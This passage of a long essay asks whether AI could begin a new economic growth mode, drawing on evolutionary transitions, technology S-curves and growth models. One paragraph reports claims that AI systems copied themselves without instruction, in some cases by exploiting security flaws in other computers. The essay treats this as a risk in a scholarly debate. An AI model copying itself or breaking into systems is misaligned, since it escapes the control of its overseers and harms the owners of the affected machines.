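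*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life*, another attempt at a unified account, also blurs the line between large and small innovations. It treats major transitions as phase transitions, like water freezing, and finds that the spread of any single useful mutation is technically a phase transition too, on a much smaller scale. Anyone applying the biologists' framework to farming and industry therefore has to use the original definition, changes in how information is stored and passed on, and decide how large a change must be to count.

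### Tipping points in human history

Bentley and O’Brien (2012), in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, made that attempt. They treat information storage and communication as basic and every other feature of cultural evolution as derivative, and they find three tipping points:

- **Language** let people store information in one another's minds. A member of a band no longer had to know everything, only who knew it. Statistical comparisons of languages suggest a date of roughly 100,000 to 200,000 years ago, though speech leaves no fossils.
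- **Storage outside the brain** became conspicuous in western Europe about 45,000 years ago, with cave art and personal ornaments. Scattered African examples are tens of thousands of years older. Writing, mass media and the internet extended this kind of storage.
- **Machines that manipulate information** can search and combine what people have stored, which removes human minds as the bottleneck in producing knowledge.

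Bentley and O'Brien define a tipping point as a threshold at which a tiny disturbance changes a system irreversibly, though the change may appear well after the disturbance. This possible delay makes the scheme hard to test against growth rates, because a defender can always say that writing took effect late. Bentley and O'Brien list possible warning signs that an observer could in principle look for in advance, such as slower recovery from shocks or wider variation. But they concede that nothing in the archaeological record would have let anyone predict the later tipping points.

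Bentley and O'Brien's explanation of the second tipping point suggests that people began to store more information because their population had grown. They cite a simulation in which skills accumulate only once enough people live in contact with one another, and they disagree with archaeologists who attribute the burst of art to a change in the human mind. Writing may have a similar history. It began in Mesopotamia in the fourth millennium BC mainly as bookkeeping, which people need only once they have harvests and debts to record.

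The number of tipping points also depends on how finely one divides inheritance. Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb, in *Evolution in Four Dimensions* (2005), distinguish four kinds: genetic, through DNA; epigenetic, through changes in how cells use their genes; behavioural, through watching and copying; and symbolic, through language and other symbols. Writing, printing and the internet all carry symbols, so none of them adds a new kind under this scheme. Language is the only clear human addition, since other animals also copy behaviour.

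Other writers divide history by energy instead. Bentley and O'Brien mention the anthropologist Leslie White, whose stages run from human muscle to domesticated animals and plants, then coal and gas, then nuclear power. The first three stages match foraging, farming and industry much better than the tipping points do. Nuclear power doesn't fit, because it started no new mode. In 2007 Robert Aunger proposed a more formal version that covers everything since the Big Bang. In his scheme, a period is a stretch in which a system handles energy at a steady level, and each transition starts with a new way of capturing energy, followed by new structures to use it and finally new means of control, including ways of handling information.

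Aunger's order reverses Bentley and O'Brien's. The sequences from farming to cities to writing and from coal to railways to the telegraph support Aunger. Printing fits his order less well, because Europeans were printing books for three centuries before they relied heavily on steam. Morris's estimates of energy capture, discussed earlier, also pose a problem for his scheme, because growth in energy use sped up at times when no growth mode began.

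### Language, writing, printing and electronic communication

Sex and language are on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's original list of major evolutionary transitions. In a 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted both, along with writing and electronic communication, among the innovations that did not change the growth rate when they arrived. If he is right, a transition in how information is passed on is not enough to start a growth mode, but the evidence for his claim is uneven.

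He has almost no data to support his conclusion about sexual reproduction, because it probably evolved long before the animal brains that his series starts with. He acknowledges that there may have been other jumps between the origin of life and human culture.

The evidence on language is not much better. Hanson's last two estimates of the forager population, half a million people around 750,000 BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC, are three doublings apart. They fit steady growth as well as they fit a population that stagnated until language appeared 150,000 years ago and then doubled about every 46,000 years. In the second case, language would have raised the growth rate to more than five times the average for the whole period. That increase would not be negligible, though it would be much smaller than the 240-fold jump Hanson attributes to farming.

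For writing, we at least have population estimates. In De Long's figures, the population growth rate rises by about three-fifths around 3000 BC, when energy capture in Morris's figures also starts growing faster. These increases are the best evidence that writing mattered for growth, but nobody can accurately measure population or energy capture that far back. Officials of the first governments were among the first to use writing, and for most of the next three thousand years only a small class of specialists could read.

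Printing has the most suggestive timing. World population grew about three times as fast between 1500 and 1700 as it had in the previous fifteen centuries, and English productivity probably began to grow around 1600, some 150 years after Gutenberg. But European ships also carried new crops between continents after 1492, which would have raised population even without printing. A stronger objection is that China had printed books by the ninth century, yet its long period of growth under the Song dynasty eventually faded.

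Electronic communication arrived in the middle of the industrial era, so world output is a poor guide to its effect. World growth rose after the first telegraph lines of the 1840s, but industry was spreading to more countries at the same time. American output per person is a cleaner test, and it has grown at about the same rate since 1820, through the telegraph, the telephone, radio and the internet. These inventions may still have helped growth by offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

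| Event | New way of storing or passing on information? | Growth at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Yes | No rise recorded, but the data could hide one |
| Cave art and ornaments | Yes | No rise recorded, with the same weakness |
| Farming | Not obviously | Large rise on Hanson's figures, which radiocarbon studies dispute |
| Writing | Yes | Small rise at most |
| Printing in Europe | Yes | Gradual rise, with several possible causes |
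| Industry | Not obviously | Large rise |
| Electronic communication | Yes | No lasting rise in American output per person |

### Whether farming needed a new kind of inheritance

Farming presents the reverse problem. Early farmers taught their children as foragers did, by talking and showing, and Bentley and O'Brien don't count farming among their tipping points. Yet they describe it as one of the more dramatic periods in the joint evolution of genes and culture. By their figures, the human population was about 6 million just before farming and has since grown roughly 1,200-fold.

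A defender of the criterion could reply that seeds store information, since crop genes recorded what each generation of farmers chose to sow. But people had been doing something similar with dogs for thousands of years before the first farms, so if breeding counts as a new way of passing on information, it began in the forager era. A defender could also use the radiocarbon evidence to deny that farming raised the long-run growth rate. Farming would then no longer be a counterexample, but it would no longer be an accepted growth mode either.

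Industry has a better claim to a transition in information. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) write in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that formal science depended on coffee houses, rapid mail, journals and peer review, which they call the new cultural technologies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. These were new ways of organising people who already used writing and print. Whether they also count as a new way of passing on information again depends on the level of detail considered.

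New ways of passing on information have therefore arrived several times without starting a growth mode, and growth can speed up without a new one arriving at the same time. A growth mode might still require certain kinds of inheritance to be in place already. Farming did not require writing, since separate peoples in several parts of the world took it up without writing. Nobody can run the same check for language, because no known people lacked it. Industry began independently only once, in a society that had both writing and print, so it would be hard to show which of them it needed.

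As Hanson suggests, "enabling" is probably the right word for language and print, but it is a weak description. Someone who knew in 1450 that printing would help make industry possible could not have said whether it would take three centuries or three thousand years.

### Humans and AI as a joint individual

Biologists and social scientists now disagree about whether AI is the next transition, partly because they focus on different halves of the 1995 definition. Rainey and Hochberg's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) focuses on the half about individuals. It asks whether people and AI systems could become so dependent on each other that natural selection acts on the combination. Its model is the eukaryotic cell, which formed when two independent microbes became one organism. Rainey and Hochberg present the idea as a possibility rather than a forecast. *Between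 Cooperation and Convergence*, an account from Rainey's own Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, calls it provocative.

Paul Rainey had already described the mechanism in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), arguing that a human and an AI system can evolve as a unit if children inherit the partnership along with their parents' genes. Society would only need to give each child an AI system copied from those its parents had used. Families with helpful systems might then have more children, who would have similar systems.

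His later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), distinguishes three routes:

1. AI systems persist and influence who has children, but don't reproduce. Rainey thinks current large language models broadly fit this description. It changes the conditions of human evolution without producing a new individual.
2. AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves, and then form a partnership with people, as the archaeon and the bacterium did.
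3. Parents reliably pass AI systems on to their children, so that the partnership itself has descendants.

Rainey puts language and tools in a different group. They have profoundly changed human evolution, but they depend on their users and have not become parts of a new individual. He also warns that the partner that starts a transition may not end up controlling the combined organism. The archaeon's descendant became the cell's nucleus, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. People could end up in the mitochondrion's position.

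Even if this happened, it might have little to do with a new growth mode. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, and at its recent pace world product doubles in about 19. Selection among families would need many generations to change anything, far too slow to produce the doubling times of weeks or months that Hanson predicts. Rainey's example of firms is more relevant. If AI systems came to hold a firm's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge, the owners could copy them into a new firm and hire new people to work with them. Firms would then have descendants that resembled them, and market competition could favour the ones that copied best. This could happen within a few years, but it would also be a faster way of spreading innovations, which the fourth criterion already covers.

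Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that an evolutionary individual need not think as a single unit, and that people and machines can think together more closely without becoming a unit of selection. Shi ranks human–AI relations on five levels. At the lowest, a person can stop using the AI without changing any mental habits. At the highest, person and machine jointly maintain and revise a shared memory of events that shapes everything from planning to feeling. Shi finds that the second level, in which AI organises information but people set the goals, is common today, and that the fifth has not been established.

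*Cognition spaces* (2026) similarly draws on the study of memes to suggest that human–AI pairs might in the long run become a new unit of selection. Memes are ideas and habits that spread from mind to mind. For most of history they could survive only in human minds and institutions, which limited them to what people could grasp and cared about, but AI loosens that limit.

### Whether AI could evolve by itself

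Szathmáry, who co-originated the theory, takes a position closer to Rainey's second route. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) warn that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which undirected selection arises in an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, such systems could also pass on acquired traits and improve by design without waiting for lucky mutations. People already pass on what they have learned through culture, but a student has to learn it again. A copied AI model has the skill from the start, which is the strongest reason to call AI a new form of inheritance.

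In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry says he thinks the danger is much further off. He examines their most advanced example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and keeps the new version if it does well on programming tests. Because people chose the tests, Boudry compares the process to corn breeding. Müller and colleagues had objected that animal breeders select traits such as milk, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people keep control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control.

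*Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, in some cases by exploiting security flaws in other computers. It argues that this copying, though not yet evolution, opens the way to an ecosystem scenario. Natural selection also requires that the copies differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how many copies they leave. The dispute is about risk, and neither side claims that evolving AI would make the economy grow faster.

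### Large models as a cultural technology

Farrell and colleagues class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as technologies that let people use information others have accumulated. They reject the premise that these models are becoming agents, whether partners or rivals. A large model gives access to what others have written, as print does, but it also compresses and reorganises that information, as markets do. A price reduces many facts about production to one number, and a model reduces an enormous body of text to patterns from which it can generate an answer. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

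Cosma Shalizi (2025), one of the four, defines a cultural technology as one that changes the process by which ideas pass between minds, as writing, printing and sound recording did. This definition closely fits the fifth criterion, so large models qualify as a transition in information. The precedents give little reason to expect a growth mode to follow, since by Hanson's account writing changed nothing at the time and printing needed centuries. Markets and bureaucracies are harder to place because the four writers see them as both causes and effects of the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The four don't predict whether large models will matter as much as print did.

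They argue that cultural technologies depend on people to supply new ideas and goals. In March 2025 they judged that AI systems able to explore the world and revise their own beliefs were still very far from human abilities. This part of their argument has aged fastest, since by September 2026 Shi could describe systems with memory, perception, physical action and continual learning, though not ones that remember as people do. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) likewise gives machines a larger role than print had. It draws on earlier work by Brinkmann and colleagues, who argued that machines now affect all three processes of cultural evolution: recommendation systems influence what people copy, chatbots pass information on, and other programs produce new strategies and scientific results. The 2026 paper predicts new dynamics in culture, not only a faster version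 of the old ones.

If machines come to produce much of what they pass on, they will fit Bentley and O'Brien's description of the third tipping point. The comparison with print will no longer hold, because printing presses didn't write the books they printed. But the case for faster growth would depend on how many useful ideas the machines produced, which falls under the third criterion. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, expect a less dramatic change. They describe AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution", which in Hanson's terms would place it inside the present growth mode.

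## Successions of technologies within one growth mode

The "Long Industrial Revolution" that Farrell and Shalizi describe covers several technologies that people called revolutionary when they arrived, such as steam, electricity and computing. All three belong to the industrial mode on Hanson's list. A common explanation is that every technology eventually runs out of possible improvements and another takes over, so steady growth can continue through many technological revolutions.

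### How S-shaped curves add up to steady growth

Most technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, describes this S-shaped path with the logistic curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here X is performance at time t, M is its ceiling, t₀ is the date when performance reaches half of M, and α sets the steepness. The growth rate is α × (1 − X/M), so a technology at 1 percent of its ceiling grows at almost the full rate α, and one at 90 percent grows at a tenth of α.

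The early part of an S-curve is easy to mistake for an exponential. Modis fitted both curves to cumulative US oil production since 1859, and they matched the data about equally well up to 1951, when the total was about 20 percent of his estimated ceiling.

Now suppose that each technology has a ceiling k times as high as the one before, and that a new one takes over every T years. On average, performance grows at

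g = ln k / T

If each new technology improves performance tenfold and a new one takes over every 20 years, performance doubles about every six years on average. Growth is fast in the middle of each technology's S-curve and slow when one technology gives way to the next. An economy has thousands of products at different points on their curves, so the fluctuations partly cancel out and total output grows more smoothly than any one industry.

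A succession of technologies produces exponential growth only if each one multiplies output by the same factor, k, and the interval between them, T, stays constant. If each technology adds the same amount as the last, k falls towards 1 and output rises in a straight line, as Philippon finds for productivity. If T shrinks by the same proportion each time, growth accelerates. S-curves alone therefore don't explain steady growth, because something must also keep new technologies arriving at regular intervals.

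Modis also argues that a chain of small S-curves forms part of a larger S-curve, which levels off too. This is probably true of any physical quantity, but it is hard to predict when the larger curve will level off. According to Modis, Gordon Moore of Intel said in 1995 that he expected five more generations of chips, which at two years each would have ended in 2005. Moore still expected three more when Modis was writing.

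### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "paradigm" to mean a method of improving a technology, such as shrinking transistors. He argues that each paradigm brings exponential growth until it exhausts its potential and another replaces it, and that the exponential rate itself rises over time.

Kurzweil's evidence is the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. They used five technologies in turn: mechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law describes only integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 (26 percent growth a year), every two years between 1950 and 1966 (41 percent), and every year by 2001 (100 percent).

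Kurzweil explains the rise with two feedback loops. Better technology helps people develop the next technology, and a technology that becomes more effective also attracts more resources. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sets this out in equations. Their main result is

growth rate of knowledge = c × N

where N is the resources that go into computing and c is a constant. If N is constant, knowledge grows exponentially. Kurzweil assumes that N grows exponentially, so the growth rate of knowledge does too.

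Sandberg objects that Kurzweil gives no reason for N to grow at a steady rate, unaffected by the knowledge it produces. If knowledge raised N, the model would reach infinity in a finite time. N's growth could also slow, because the resources have to come from the rest of the economy. If spending on computing started at 1 percent of output and doubled every 5 years, while output doubled every 20, computing would absorb all output after about 44 years. Kurzweil therefore needs to show that computing also speeds up the whole economy, since otherwise the second loop must weaken.

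Kurzweil extends the law to technology in general, estimating that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. On that assumption, the first decade of this century brings 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, the second brings 40, and the whole century brings about 20,000. By now the rate should be more than five times what it was in 2001. World product has not sped up nearly that much, as it took 19 years to double after 2000.

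Even if the law were correct, it would not describe a growth mode, because a mode's growth rate must rise and then settle, and in Kurzweil's account the rate never settles.

### Paradigms and technological revolutions

Economists of innovation use "paradigm" more narrowly. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), Giovanni Dosi adapted the term from Thomas Kuhn's work on science. Carlota Perez, in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (2009), explains it as a tacit agreement among the people developing a technology about what counts as an improvement. For example, engineers expect each microprocessor to be faster, smaller and cheaper than the last. In the 1950s and 1960s, makers of cars and aircraft expected each model to be bigger.

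A paradigm guides many small improvements until few worthwhile ones remain. Perez's example is home electrical appliances, which began with the refrigerator and the washing machine and ended with the electric can-opener and carving knife. Groups of related products thus follow S-curves, as single products do.

She calls a still larger group a technological revolution. Its technologies depend on one another, and together they can transform industries that had no part in developing them. She identifies five since the late eighteenth century.

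| Revolution | Opening event | Year | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | Arkwright's cotton mill, Cromford | 1771 | 58 |
| Steam and railways | Test of the *Rocket* locomotive | 1829 | 46 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant, Pittsburgh | 1875 | 33 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | First Ford Model T | 1908 | 63 |
| Information and telecommunications | Intel's microprocessor | 1971 | – |

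The intervals between Perez's technological revolutions average 50 years and show no tendency to shrink, which is some evidence against Kurzweil's claim that paradigm shifts come ever faster. But four intervals are a small sample, and Perez's revolutions are much larger than Kurzweil's paradigm shifts.

Perez (2015), in *From long waves to great surges*, describes a typical sequence for a new set of technologies. Investors rush in until a bubble bursts, as in the railway panic of the 1840s and the crash of 1929. A recession of two to thirteen years follows, and then a longer period of prosperity in which the technologies spread throughout the economy. Eventually they mature, and people begin to combine the next set.

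Earlier economists looked for technological revolutions in output figures, as waves of fast and slow growth lasting about fifty years. Perez abandoned that approach because the dates didn't fit. The older scheme placed the 1920s in a downswing, although the American economy was growing fast and many of the technologies behind the boom after the Second World War were already spreading. She now dates each revolution by how widely its technologies have spread.

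Carlota Perez's five technological revolutions affect the whole economy, as growth modes do, but they differ from growth modes in their effect on the growth rate. Four of the five began after 1820, yet American output per person has kept growing at a steady 1.7 percent a year. If each of those four had only doubled the growth rate, it would now be about 27 percent.

In the formula for a chain of technologies, a paradigm supplies the next S-curve. It renews growth in one field or, if it is as broad as Perez's revolutions, keeps the economy growing at its existing rate. A new growth mode raises the whole economy's growth rate, ln k / T, by a large factor and sustains the increase over many doublings.

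### Why fast-growing sectors slow down

A simple model can show why, as Hanson observes, fast-growing sectors almost always slow down to the pace of the economy around them.

Suppose that a sector's own products account for a share a of its inputs, and that it buys the rest from an economy growing at rate g₀. Its methods improve by z a year. In the long run its output grows at

g = g₀ + z / (1 − a)

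A sector that makes half its own inputs (a = 0.5) and improves by 5 percent a year (z = 5 percent) grows 10 percentage points faster than the rest of the economy. As its technology nears the top of its S-curve, z falls towards zero and, for any a below 1, the sector slows to the economy's pace.

Demand can limit a sector's effect on total growth even while the sector keeps improving. If buyers always spend 2 percent of their income on its products, prices fall as fast as relative output rises. The sector then adds only about 2 percent of its own growth rate to total growth, however many units it makes.

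A sector that escaped both limits would change the whole economy quickly. If it started at 1 percent of output and grew 20 percent a year in value while everything else grew 3 percent, it would be half the economy after about 30 years, and total growth would then be 11.5 percent.

In Hanson's rare exception, a new sector keeps growing as fast after it comes to dominate the economy. For this to happen, the sector must produce nearly all its own inputs, and its products must be able to replace much of what people bought before. Farming plausibly met both conditions. Farmers produced their own seed, animals and food, and could feed the children who became the next farmers. Their crops replaced wild food and took over the land it grew on.

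### Steam, electricity and computing

Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies. Such technologies have great scope for improvement at first, eventually have many uses across the economy, and make other technologies more productive. If any single invention could start a growth mode, it should be one of these.

Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam contributed to the growth of output per worker in Britain. He added the contribution of investment in steam engines and railways to the saving from better engines. He measured the first by multiplying the growth of this equipment per worker by its share of national income. As an example of the second, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices between 1870 and 1910. Across the 9.66 million horsepower in use, this saved 1.84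 percent of national output, or about 0.05 percent a year.

He compared his results with estimates for computing, software and telecommunications in American business by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

| Technology and place | Period | Contribution to yearly growth in output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
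| Steam, Britain | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing and telecoms, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| Computing and telecoms, United States | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| Computing and telecoms, United States | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam had almost no effect on growth during the Industrial Revolution itself. In 1830, six decades after James Watt's patent, British steam engines supplied only as much power as waterwheels. Over 150 years, steam raised output per worker to about 23 percent above what it would otherwise have been. Crafts concludes that explaining nineteenth-century growth mainly by steam is "surely misconceived".

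His figures leave out some indirect effects, such as the larger factories that better engines made possible after 1850. They also don't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, since people would have invested in something else. But steam's direct contribution is so small that the indirect effects would have to be many times larger for steam to explain the industrial mode.

Steam power itself improved in steps. Engines before Watt's burned 30 pounds of coal to do work that his did with 12.5. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century, and engines at still higher pressure cut it to 2 in the early twentieth. Each step reduced coal use to about 40 percent of its previous level.

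If growth depended on one general-purpose technology at a time, it should slow when an old one is nearly exhausted and its successor is still immature. Some economists attribute a supposed British slowdown in the late nineteenth century to such a gap between steam and electricity. Crafts found little sign of a slowdown. Statistical tests show at most a slight weakening in productivity growth, and steam engines contributed more to output per worker in industry after 1870 than before.

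Electricity had its main effect on American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) also compared electricity with steam and computing, and a related paper, *A New Growth Accounting Perspective* (Crafts 2002), found that steam's effect was small and slow compared with the other two. Electricity transformed factories and homes, but it is a poor candidate for a growth mode because it was not followed by a lasting increase in the growth rate of American output per person.

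Computing is the hardest case. Oliner and Sichel's figures imply that everything else in the American economy contributed 0.64 to 0.68 percentage points in all three periods. Computing and telecoms therefore account for the whole rise in productivity growth, from 1.54 percent a year in the early 1990s to 2.43 percent after 1995, though the faster growth did not last. Crafts notes that the American figures adjust prices for quality, which exaggerates the contrast with steam by somewhat less than 0.2 points.

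These figures also explain how computer hardware could double in power every year or two for decades without speeding up the world economy. After 1995, the industries that made computers, software and telecoms equipment produced only 2.5 percent of American business output. They contributed 0.77 points to overall productivity growth, which implies that their own productivity rose by about 31 percent a year. Prices fell so fast that these industries remained a small part of the economy even though they sold far more computing power.

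### Charts of accelerating milestones

Other writers measure progress by counting major events. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected thirteen lists of turning points between the Big Bang and the present. He assumed that all were equally important, and that a turning point brought a larger jump in complexity if the next one followed sooner. The gaps shrink sharply towards the present. Modis fitted a logistic curve and concluded that change was already at its fastest. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade.

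We can't settle this from the data, because the shrinking gaps may come from the choice of events. Suppose someone lists one event for each halving of the distance to the present, at 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gaps are 500, 250 and 125 years, so progress seems to be accelerating towards a climax today. The same rule applied in 1900 would have put the climax in 1900. People remember recent events better and find them more dramatic, as Sandberg points out, so an honest compiler could produce such a list without noticing. It would be useful to check whether lists compiled in earlier centuries show the same acceleration towards their own dates.

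Small samples make this worse. Gerald Hawkins fitted a formula to five "mindsteps", his word for fundamental shifts in human thinking. In the formula, each gap between mindsteps is a quarter of the one before, which implies infinitely many mindsteps before about 2053.

Modis later checked his forecast against events. In an update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reports that an exponential trend would have brought major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he saw none. The logistic curve predicted the next one for around 2033. But a supporter of Kurzweil could argue that the smartphone or deep learning was a major milestone, and Modis has no independent measure of importance to rule them out. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) has since counted AI as a milestone comparable to the internet. If AI is the milestone he had predicted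 for around 2033, it came early. He expects the next in about 2050.

Even a list that everyone accepted would show only how often important things happen, not how fast the economy grows.

### When a series could become a mode

Successive technologies can raise the growth rate if they arrive more often as the economy grows. In a model Sandberg describes, larger cities produce more wealth per person, so their growth accelerates until they run short of some resource and need an innovation to continue. If output rises with city size to the power β, the time between these shortages is proportional to 1 / X^(β − 1), where X is the city's size at the start of the cycle. With β at 1.15, a city ten times as large needs innovations about 1.4 times as often. Growth is faster than exponential as long as the innovations arrive in time.

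If the interval between new technologies shrinks steadily, growth accelerates continuously. To produce a distinct mode, the interval would have to fall sharply and then stay roughly constant. If each wave of new technologies doubles world product, Hanson's figures imply a wave every 860 years in farming societies and every 15 years in industrial ones. Steam is only one part of such a wave, which would explain why it could be famous and still too small to account for the change. The industrial mode differs in how quickly such technologies arrive in many fields at once, so its cause would have to be something that affects all those fields, such as better research methods or faster ways of spreading results.

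A single chain of technologies could also start a mode by spreading into the rest of the economy, as in Hanson's rare exception. Observers could check for this early by tracking the fast sector's share of output as well as its growth rate. The American computing and telecoms sector's share of business output rose from 1.4 percent in 1974–1990 to 2.5 percent in 1996–2001. If the share had kept doubling about every 20 years, it would reach half of output in the 2080s.

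## What machine intelligence would have to do to qualify

The computing sector would reach half of output well before the 2080s if its products could replace workers in addition to office equipment. Whether that would begin a new growth mode depends on the criterion, and under each criterion the argument that it would has premises that could be false. Machines might learn to do most jobs but cost too much to multiply quickly, or AI research might speed itself up without doing much for the rest of the economy.

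### Labour that output can buy

Machine intelligence would restore the feedback loop between output and the number of workers, because companies could buy machine workers as they now buy lorries. Savings could then pay for more workers and more equipment together, and doubling both would roughly double output.

Each unit of capital, now including machine workers, would then yield the same output however much capital there was. Economists call this an AK model, because output is a constant, A, times capital, K. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* explains, accumulating capital in such a model never runs into diminishing returns. Even with no new technology and no more people, the economy grows at

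growth = s × (Y/K) − depreciation

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest, Y/K is yearly output per unit of capital, and depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. If s is 0.25, depreciation is 0.05, and Y/K is one third, roughly its level in rich countries now, the economy grows by 3.3 percent a year. Raising Y/K to 1.5 would increase growth to 32.5 percent a year.

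Both economies have the same new loop. The slower one doubles every 21 years, no faster than the world economy does now, but it no longer needs more people or better technology to keep growing. The loop criterion would count both as new modes, while a test based on a lasting jump in growth would count only the faster one.

The yield depends mostly on what a machine worker costs. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a review from the research institute Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that growth would exceed 30 percent a year if a machine as productive as the average American worker cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7) to build, where s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. The table extends their calculation to other costs, with s at 0.25 and depreciation at 0.05.

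| Cost of a machine worker | Output per unit of capital | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.30 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| $50,000 | 0.65 | 11% | 6.5 years |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 32.5% | 2.5 years |
| $5,000 | 3.2 | 76% | 1.2 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate of the cost of a machine worker was also about $15,000. They guessed that a human brain does a million billion operations a second and priced the hardware needed to match it. If the brain does ten times as much, a machine worker costs $150,000 and the economy grows more slowly than it does now. The estimate also assumes software as efficient as the brain. In its favour, it assumes no further fall in hardware prices, and they found that delays of a few years in building machine workers would lower growth only slightly.

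The machines must also be useful in almost every industry. In his 1998 essay on the two modes of investment, Hanson argued that a technology can switch the world to fast growth only if it greatly raises the return on the worst project that investors would still fund. If only one industry earns high returns, investors put money into it until its returns fall to those available elsewhere. Returns on a machine that could replace only programmers would soon fall in this way.

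### Hanson's model of machine minds

The table above holds the cost of a machine worker fixed, but computers have been getting cheaper for decades. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adds this price decline to a growth model. Output depends on technology, labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, including education, and a machine mind counts as labour. While a machine mind costs more than it could earn, investors build none, and wages rise with output per person. Once it pays for itself, investors build as many as the demand for labour supports.

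The steady growth rate in Hanson's model is

growth = (*t* + *h* × *n* + *m* × *p*) / (1 − *k* − *m*)

where *t* is the growth rate of general technology, *n* that of the human population, and *p* the rate at which computer prices fall. The other letters are the weights of human labour (*h*), computers (*m*) and other capital (*k*) in production. Hanson chose what he considered conservative values. Technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, so *p* is about 35 percent. Other capital has a weight of 0.5, labour 0.25 and ordinary computers 0.02. When machine minds take over, labour's weight moves from people to computers.

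| Percentage points a year | Before machine minds | After |
|---|---|---|
| From general technology | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| From human population growth | 0.4 | 0 |
| From cheaper computers | 0.7 | 9.4 |
| Total | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| Multiplied through reinvestment by | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Growth of world product | 4.3 | 45 |

If machine intelligence cut the doubling time of world product from 16 years to 18 months, growth would pass Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. But this tenfold jump would be smaller than the 57-fold step from farming to industry.

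Nearly all of the jump comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling, the economy with machine minds would grow by 4.3 percent a year, the same rate as before. If prices halved every ten years, it would grow by 12.5 percent a year. For the fast growth to last seven doublings, as earlier modes did, computer prices would have to fall about fortyfold over eleven years. Whether machine minds start a new growth mode in this model therefore depends on how much further computer hardware can improve.

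Hanson's economy would also be Malthusian. Investors would keep adding machine minds until each earned only enough to repay the cost of making it. As computers got cheaper, that cost would fall, and wages would fall with it, possibly below what a person needs to live on. World output would grow faster than ever while output per mind fell. People could still get richer if they owned a constant share of the capital, including the machines. Measures of growth would diverge more than they do for farming, because output per head would depend on whether statisticians count the machines as part of the population.

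The model ignores depreciation and lets investors produce machine minds instantly, and both simplifications raise growth. It also assumes that technology improves at the same rate whatever happens to the economy, which lowers growth. In a variation where technology improves with production experience, moving 4 percent of labour's weight to machines cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Moving slightly more makes growth keep accelerating without settling at a steady rate. Hanson set this version aside as too dramatic.

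### When automated research can sustain itself

If machines did research, the size of the human population would no longer limit the number of researchers. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, distinguishes using AI for research from using it to produce ordinary goods and services. In their model, fully automating both can make growth explode.

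Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* surveys growth models in which AI could lower the growth rate, raise it permanently, or make it climb without limit. In some models, output becomes infinite in a finite time. Of these outcomes, only a permanent rise fits the definition of a growth mode. Research that kept accelerating would begin a mode only if something, such as the time it takes to build factories, later held growth at a new level.

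Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for acceleration when machines can do all the work. In the notation of the idea production function, it is

λ/(1 − φ) + β > 1

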